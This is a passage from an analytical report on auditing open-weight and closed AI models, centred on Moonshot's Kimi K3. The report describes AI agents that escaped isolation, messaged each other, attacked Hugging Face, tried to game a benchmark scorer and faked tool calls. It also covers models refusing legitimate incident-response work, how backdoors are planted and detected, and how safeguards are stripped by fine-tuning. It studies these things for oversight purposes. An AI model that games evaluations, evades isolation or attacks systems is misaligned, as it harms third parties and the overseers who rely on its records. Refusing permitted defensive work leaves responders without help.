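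Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed more direct proof, saying that many Chinese models carry watermarks from American ones, according to MeriTalk. A model trained on watermarked text can reproduce traces of the watermark. An auditor with K3's weights could generate enough text for a statistical test, but would need the watermark's secret key to run it. Unless the key's owner shares it with someone independent, outsiders cannot verify the claim.

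The September advisory also suggests that American companies should subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If the same alterations later turned up in a published model, that would be good evidence of distillation. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### Releases that include the data

A few developers publish far more than the finished weights. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 2 with its training data, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). K2 Horizon, which isn't one of Moonshot's Kimi models, is a similar release. An auditor can search the training data for another model's outputs instead of inferring their presence from the finished model's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues knew what was in OLMo 2's training data, so they could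 compare passages from it with passages the model hadn't been trained on.

The published data might still be incomplete. An auditor can test for this by loading one checkpoint, training it on the data listed next in the logs, and comparing the result with the following checkpoint. Rounding makes an exact match unlikely, but a large difference would suggest the developer had used other data or settings. Rerunning a short stretch takes a small fraction of the computation needed for the full run. Moonshot's release of K3 allows neither check.

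The American company Arcee published an earlier checkpoint, TrueBase, alongside Trinity Large, its MoE model with 400 billion total parameters. TrueBase was saved after the first 10 trillion tokens of training, before Arcee had trained the model to follow instructions. If TrueBase repeats the same falsehood as the finished model, the falsehood didn't come from the later training. An auditor with only the finished weights would have to guess whether it did.

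Arcee used over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for TrueBase, according to VentureBeat, much of it web pages rewritten to be more compact. The rewriting may have introduced its own patterns, and an auditor can't look for them in the data unless Arcee publishes that too. VentureBeat therefore goes too far in praising TrueBase as an "unspoiled" model that allows "authentic audits".

### Behaviour that no test has triggered

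A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. For example, a coding model might normally write safe programs but add a security hole when the prompt contains a particular phrase.

Ordinary testing is poor at finding this. If 10,000 test prompts produce no bad behaviour, the true rate is very likely below 0.03%, but only for prompts like those in the test, and an attacker chooses a trigger that nobody else would type. K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens allows about $10^{26}$ five-token triggers, and trying them all at a million prompts per second would take about three trillion years.

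An auditor with access to the weights still can't always detect a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. For an ordinary classifier $f$ with the outputs 0 and 1, the backdoored version is

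$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attacker who has planted a backdoor that checks for signatures can flip the model's decision on any input by hiding a signature in small changes to that input. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist, as most cryptographers believe. An auditor with the weights, however, might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

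The second construction stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model in which the trainer draws a large set of random numbers, leaves them fixed, and trains only one layer on top of them. A dishonest trainer follows the usual procedure but draws the numbers from a secretly skewed distribution. Telling the skewed numbers from properly drawn ones is as hard as a problem called continuous learning with errors, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. To rule out this tampering, the trainer would have to prove that the random numbers came from the correct distribution, in addition to publishing the data.

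K3, which Moonshot trained in many stages, is very different from these models, so the theorem doesn't establish that anyone could hide a backdoor in it equally well. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem does rule out a test that detects backdoors in every model. A clean scan of K3 can therefore lower the suspicion of a backdoor, but can't prove that there is none.

Scanners can still catch less careful attackers. Microsoft researchers describe one in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It exploits the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

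1. The scanner gives the model the markers that normally open a conversation and lets it continue, so that it may reproduce some of its training examples.
2. It collects recurring fragments of this text as possible triggers.
3. It inserts each fragment into ordinary prompts and looks at the model's internals. A real trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output unusually predictable.
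4. It ranks the fragments and reports the most suspicious.

The scanner works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and it doesn't train the model, so it takes fairly little compute. It needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code is harder to find because its output varies. The models in the tests had at most 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many.

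A narrower worry is that a Chinese model might send its users' data to China. Just Security argues that this can't happen when people run the weights entirely on American hardware, although trained-in political bias remains. That is right for a model that only returns text, but if an agent can run commands and reach the internet, a backdoor could make it upload files. Blocking the agent's network access protects against this more reliably than searching the weights for triggers.

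### Who used the model, and for what

Anthropic can keep records of how people use Claude through its service. In one case, it found an app studio using Claude to impersonate real people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas wrote to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Counts like these give some idea of how common a kind of misuse is, and the company can ban the accounts involved.

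Moonshot has no request logs for copies of K3 on other people's machines. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. K3's size limits the loss of information somewhat, because few people can run a 1.5-terabyte model privately and much of its use probably goes through hosting companies that can log requests. But each company sees only its own customers' requests, and a group with its own servers need not keep any records.

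Download counts don't measure how many people use K3. One company can download the model once and serve a million people, while another's servers download the same files every time they restart.

Names are unreliable too, because altered versions often keep the original one. QuantTrio's 2.5-bit copy still has "Kimi-K3" in its name, and Featherless AI offers its eight-bit version as Kimi K3. Semafor points out that people can strip open models of their guardrails, and they don't have to rename the result. If investigators learn that a hacker used "Kimi K3", they can't assume that it was the model Moonshot released, or that it would have refused anything. The hashes would show whether it was Moonshot's release, but only if the investigators obtain the hacker's files.

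Hosted providers' records also have gaps. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists that reached Claude through a service that stores no conversations. The platform's developer also routed biology questions that Claude would block to more permissive models, where Anthropic couldn't see them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of any of these cases unless it opens its logs to auditors.

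## Can auditors of closed models get comparable access without publication?

A company can show auditors its logs, and even its weights, without publishing either. Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss serious problems. They argued that a rigorous audit needs access to the model's internals and information about how the company built and deployed it.

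### What black-box tests miss

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss rare failures and backdoors. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying flaw. When a request gets no answer, the auditor often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, which was a problem in Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3.

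An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. This works best on image models, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas text consists of separate tokens. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive, but gradient searches find different failures, such as strings of apparent gibberish that human testers wouldn't think to type. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from gradient searches on an open-weight model, so published weights already help people test or attack closed models.

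Their example of what activations can add is less convincing. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. But a large model very probably does represent a user's politics, since this helps it predict text, and finding that representation wouldn't show whether the model panders. A classifier that fails could also simply be weak.

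Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. K3's download contains little of this, so an invited auditor could learn things that someone with only the published weights can't.

Auditors still need black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access gives direct evidence of how a particular system behaves.

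### Access without a copy

Structured access lets auditors use a model under controlled conditions while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Bucknall and Trager argued for it in 2023, and Casper and colleagues describe several versions.

**Research interfaces.** The auditor runs white-box tests remotely but can't copy the parameters. It's hard to decide what such an interface may return, because internal vectors can give the weights away. Suppose a layer multiplies each incoming vector $x$ by a secret matrix $W$, and the interface returns both $x$ and the result $Wx$. If $x$ has $n$ numbers, the auditor collects $n$ such pairs, writes the inputs as the columns of a matrix $X$ and the results as the columns of $H$, and solves

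$$H = WX \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = HX^{-1}$$

This works as long as no input is a combination of the others. For vectors as long as K3's, about 7,168 tokens of text could be enough, apart from rounding errors. An interface that returned only a probe's score would reveal much less, but would also rule out open-ended exploration. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

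With **staff-run queries**, the auditor writes and debugs tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to the developer, whose staff run them on the real model and data.

The auditor can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, with full access to the model but no way to take it away. More than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear facilities in much the same way. Financial auditors also see confidential records, under contracts and laws that punish leaks and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a bigger risk of leaks than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

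An auditor in a secure room could also record hashes of the weight files. Combined with the cryptographic or hardware proofs described earlier, those hashes could show whether customers are using the audited model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that grades audits of a company's overall safety and security practices by how much confidence they justify. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, suggests in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations be organised around the developer's own safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify each claim and report the results publicly. Readers would then know which claims the evaluators tested, which they can't learn from a general statement that a model is safe.

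### What outside evaluators have received

Government institutes have tested closed models for years under voluntary agreements. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). They used jailbreaks to get the model to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

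By July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI had better access to the closed American models than to K3. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards disabled, but could reach K3 only through a hosted service.

Private evaluators have received similar access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the nonprofit METR (2026) got API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed it.

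### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another, on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts published models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

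Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free GPT-5.6 Sol use for the analysis.

| Evidence | What the investigators had | What they couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | About 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Most messages sent through other channels |
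| Transcripts | About 1,300, with the agents' raw reasoning | Whether the agents had tampered with some of them in ways too subtle to notice |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | How the unreleased research model behind the other 95% behaves in new tests, because they couldn't run it |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI's own report, which they didn't see before publication |
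| Company systems | Datasets that OpenAI supplied, some at their request | The infrastructure itself, which they couldn't search |
| Scope | Almost entirely 7 to 13 July | Similar message boards in training since May, how the behaviour arose, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate |

At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board.

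To check that selection, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good test of whether the two datasets are consistent with each other, but OpenAI supplied both, and the test would not have detected agents missing from both. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts, and OpenAI told them there was none.

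The agents also made the records less reliable by faking tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious trials. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors by the analysis agents but no lies, and they aren't confident that they would have detected a lie.

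OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could state publicly whether it had removed anything important. They note one redaction, about how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased model.

METR has asked for much more access than this. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for similar cases. At OpenAI the investigators got transcripts and interviews, but not the main model or its training data, so they could describe in detail what the agents did but couldn't explain why training had produced agents that would do it.

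### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

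On 18 September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

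METR's arrangement, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October, is stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes it as the highest of three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Anthropic has to approve it |
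| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, and evaluators can dispute them publicly |
| 3 (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it tries to share details when they matter. Anyone can read the equivalent information about K3 in its settings file.

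OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample intermediate versions of the model and read monitoring records.
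- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave after training.
- **Goodfire** analyses models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

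Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's team can talk to a list of employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, so an employee's tip can start an inquiry but can't serve as evidence on its own. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain its limits as an essential part of the agreement.

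Employees may still hold back when talking to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in October for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will hear less from them, whatever the reason for the firings.

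### Negotiated access and published weights

| | Negotiated access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Can include logs, filters, training records and unreleased models, if the company agrees | Everything inside the released model, but nothing about the service and usually no training data |
| Independence | The company picks the evaluators and sometimes pays them | Auditors need no permission, but have to pay for hardware or find a funder |
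| Who gets in | Six private organisations at Anthropic and OpenAI, plus government institutes | Anyone who can afford to run the model |
| Freedom to publish | Ranges from prior approval to redactions that evaluators can dispute | The developer has no say in advance |
| Repeatability | Another team needs an invitation, and the company has to have kept the same model and records | Anyone can repeat a test with the same files, settings and software |

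The July attack is the best argument for letting auditors work inside the company. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Publishing weights wouldn't have helped either. The main model was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so outsiders wouldn't have had a copy even if OpenAI had published the weights of all its products.

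Embedded evaluators could also answer questions that outsiders can't answer from the weights alone. They could switch a company's filter on and off, search the training data for another company's outputs, or check the logs to see whether some customers' requests go to a different model.

Under negotiated access, the developer decides which run or which week evaluators examine, and it can let the contract lapse. Evaluators who hope to be invited back have a reason to phrase their findings gently, even if they have a formal right to publish. Moonshot, by contrast, can't take K3 back from an auditor who dislikes it. Negotiated access will keep this weakness unless the law gives auditors a right of entry.

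The small number of evaluators is a separate weakness. METR has staff at Anthropic, is assessing OpenAI's largest training run, helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and is now investigating Anthropic's incidents. If METR misreads the evidence, hardly anyone else has seen enough of it to notice.

Neither kind of access can replace the other. Published weights provide better evidence on questions about a model, such as whether it can write a working exploit, because sceptics can repeat the test. They don't help with questions about a company, such as whether its monitors cover all its agents. An evaluator with access to the company's records is the best source available for those.

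### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers who want to test a closed model have only an ordinary account, which the company can suspend. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Fear of suspension alone can lead researchers to study milder problems or share their findings only with close contacts.

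Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Because a researcher's prompts can look just like an attacker's, the proposal is either to have trusted universities or nonprofits, rather than the company, decide who gets a protected account, or to give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

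Many companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these an inadequate substitute, partly because admission can depend on knowing someone at the company. The embedded programmes of 2026 provide much deeper access, but the companies still choose whom to admit.

The safe-harbour idea had not solved the problem at OpenAI by the summer of 2026, when the company revoked Agarwal's API key over biology questions he had sent for grading. This is only one case, and OpenAI may not have known that he was auditing another company's model, which a university or nonprofit vouching for him could have explained.

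## Does the gain in outside verification justify publishing the weights?

A developer that invites auditors in decides what they see and can end the arrangement. If it publishes the weights, it permanently gives up that control over auditors, but also over everyone else who downloads the files.

The case for publishing, as far as auditing goes, has four premises:

1. Outsiders find faults that the developer misses.
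2. Other outsiders can repeat the findings.
3. People who defend computer systems can use the model themselves.
4. No company decides who may look.

The four premises hold up fairly well, but they justify publishing the weights only if the gains also outweigh the harm from copies nobody can recall. Most of the dispute is about that harm.

### Testing the premises

Outsiders find things that developers miss or leave out. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it further behind American models than DeepSeek's own figures showed. But some of this work doesn't need weights. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* names two uses that mostly require them: fine-tuning a model and examining its internals. The rest is prompting, which anyone with an API key can do. So without published weights, outsiders would mainly miss faults that appear only after further training or inside the model.

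Publishing the weights also doesn't oblige anyone to examine them. Far fewer people can run a 1.5-terabyte model than can read source code on a laptop, although supporters of open weights often compare them to open-source software. Auditors may also have little time to examine a model while it is current, since Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro after about 100 days.

Outsiders can repeat each other's tests if they use the same files, but many people run altered versions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a model that passed its safety evaluation can be modified into any number of versions that would have failed, and that no mechanism exists for testing those versions before people use them. A well-replicated result on Moonshot's K3 is therefore weak evidence about a retrained copy. A company that hosts fine-tuning itself can at least detect a harmful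 version and switch it off.

It's true that no company decides who may look, but the cost of the hardware still keeps many people out.

### How Hugging Face investigated the July attack

The best example of defenders needing published weights is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. (A later technical summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 attacker actions.)

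They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and quotes Hugging Face's later report that the models "refused a large part of that work". It is unclear from the two accounts whether the models declined or a filter stopped the requests.

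The team switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours, while Hugging Face says such work usually takes days. The attacker data and the credentials it contained never left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had started its reconstruction with open models before the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face's business is hosting published models, so it has a stake in this story. But its account is specific, and the company most embarrassed by the attack agrees with the outline. The incident shows that defenders need a capable model that no provider can block during an emergency.

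The case for publishing every new model is weaker. GLM-5.2 was good enough even though stronger closed models existed. A provider could also lift its filters for incident responders it had vetted in advance, although their data would still go to the provider. Hugging Face writes that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a model tested and ready before they need it.

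We also can't tell from the incident whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, because most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that nobody outside OpenAI could download.

### What the developer gives up

A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but publication can't be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this one of the defining features of the problem. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, produced the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, so it doesn't just reflect the view of closed-model companies. It concludes that developers should take precautions at a lower level of capability for open models than for closed ones, because they can't monitor use, restrict access or roll back a release afterwards.

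People with the weights can also remove the model's refusals. Researchers have tried to train models to resist this, but according to a November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo that training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

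K3 costs much more to alter and run. An adapter alone costs about $3,100 by the earlier estimate, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-funded groups. The expense limits the risk less than it seems, because only one group has to remove the refusals and share the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

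When someone finds a fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. How much this matters depends on whom the fault hurts. If K3 wrote insecure code, its users would want the fix, and a hosting company could install it for all its customers at once, much as with open-source software. But if K3 turned out to be very good at breaking into networks, the comparison with open-source software would fail, because the people who would have to install the fix are attackers, and they would keep the old copy.

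### Outside testing usually starts too late to stop a release

Outsiders can begin testing the weights of most open models only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw them. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the model. Agarwal's audit of K3 came two weeks after Moonshot released the weights. UK AISI wrote in July 2026 that it would test K3 the same way as other open models once Moonshot had published it.

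If one of these tests had found a severe danger, the developer could have warned people, asked hosting companies to stop serving the model and changed the next version. If the operator of a closed model had learned of the same danger after launch, it could have added a filter the same day or taken the model offline.

The order matters even to someone who expects the release to do more good than harm. Take a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous. Say that publishing a safe model is worth 10 and publishing a dangerous one costs 100. Publishing at once then has an expected value of

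$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 100 = 4.5$$

which looks worthwhile. Now let testers examine the weights first. The delay costs 1, and the tests catch 80% of dangerous models:

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 0.2 \times 100 - 1 = 7.5$$

With $p$ for the probability of danger, $d$ for the share of dangerous models that testing catches, $H$ for the harm and $c$ for the cost of delay, testing first is better whenever

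$$p \, d \, H > c$$

provided that the tests don't stop safe models by mistake.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable values of $p$ or $H$ for a real model. The example is useful for showing the effect of $d$, the share of dangerous models that testers would catch. If testers can reach the model only through a filtered service and $d$ is only 10%, the left side falls from 4 to 0.5, and the delay does more harm than it prevents. A waiting period is worthwhile only if testers can run the right tests during it.

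### How much a release adds to what attackers already have

The harm from a release also depends on what attackers could do without it. For hacking, the best public evidence is UK AISI's study of how far open models trail closed ones.

UK AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen of the tasks suit a person with technical training but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. The institute also ran each model ten times on the 32-step company network it used for K3. It then looked for the closed model with the most similar results.

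| Open model | Closest closed model on the short tasks | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time. V4 Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that wasn't the strongest even when it was released, so its lag there was more than seven months.

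For open models released between January and September 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. The gap has probably narrowed, but the new figure comes from only two models. The institute gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a model can stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long task going.

UK AISI's set-up may have made the open models look weaker than they are. UK AISI made no special effort to bring out their best performance and didn't run them through their developers' own services. It mentions the choice of service only as a caveat about cost, but a badly configured host can also lower scores.

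Cost matters for misuse. At list prices, one full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally declined a task, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again.

UK AISI describes the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix flaws before anyone can run similarly capable models without safeguards. The institute warns that this estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that were unusually large advances in April 2026.

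Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can ask how much the model would add to the open models that people can already download. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI staff, acting as attackers, fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The result was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, it might add a little in biology, but OpenAI judged that it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release.

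Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's testing methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI ran further experiments in response to METR and other reviewers. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights, and OpenAI made that decision alone. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says OpenAI acted "without external oversight", which is true of the decision but unfair to the review of the methods. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the tests used a near-final version of the model, so an outsider who repeats them on the released weights shouldn't expect identical results.

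Transformer's better objection is that the existing open models used for comparison keep improving. If every developer treats a three-point gain on some test of dangerous skills as too small to matter, open models could gain 30 points over ten releases, and every release would have passed. The baseline was already high in 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one biology test gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. When rivals have already published models that good, a new release can easily meet the standard of "no substantial advance."

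Few developers report even this much testing. In the RAND publication *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices assume the weights will stay private, and they propose four approaches for open models. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names gpt-oss as the only frontier open model known to its authors whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't check unpublished results.

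### Between a closed model and a published one

Developers have several options between keeping a model closed and publishing it on the first day:

| Choice | What outsiders can test before publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API first, weights later | The service, through its filters | Outsiders can't retrain the model or read its internals |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Some of what further training brings out | The developer sets the rules and can see the tests |
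| Early weights for vetted testers | Nearly everything a public release would allow | A leak has the same effect as publication, and the developer picks the testers |
| Publishing a smaller model | The smaller model only | Results may not carry over to the larger one |
| Publishing a filtered version, trained without hazardous material | The filtered version, if testers get it early | The missing knowledge can return through further training or the prompt |

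Filtering the training data looks more promising than training a finished model to refuse. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse more robustly, although the update calls technical safeguards for open models immature overall. Filtering should work best for specialised knowledge, such as parts of biology. It seems less likely to work for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

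If a company publishes only a filtered or smaller version of a model and serves the full model through its API, outside auditors have no reference copy of the model that customers use.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes combining these options into stages, such as monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. The developer would widen access only when evidence from the previous stage supports it. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. The stages also have to move quickly, or what defenders learn will be out of date.

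The company's own model, Inkling, didn't go through public stages. SiliconANGLE's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* (2026) reports that the full weights of this MoE model, with 975 billion total and about 41 billion active parameters, came out on launch day, 15 July. The outside testing took place before that. Four organisations had early access:

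- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children.
- FAR.AI tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage.

Thinking Machines also ran its own tests and a worst-case fine-tuning study. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. OpenAI used the same moving baseline, but Thinking Machines says a model isn't safe to publish just because it doesn't advance the frontier. It also asked whether Inkling's ease of customisation or ability to handle images and sound could make harmful abilities easier to use.

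K3 launched as a hosted service 11 days before its weights were released. During those 11 days, UK AISI and CAISI ran some of their cyber tests on the hosted version, and ordinary researchers could only send prompts.

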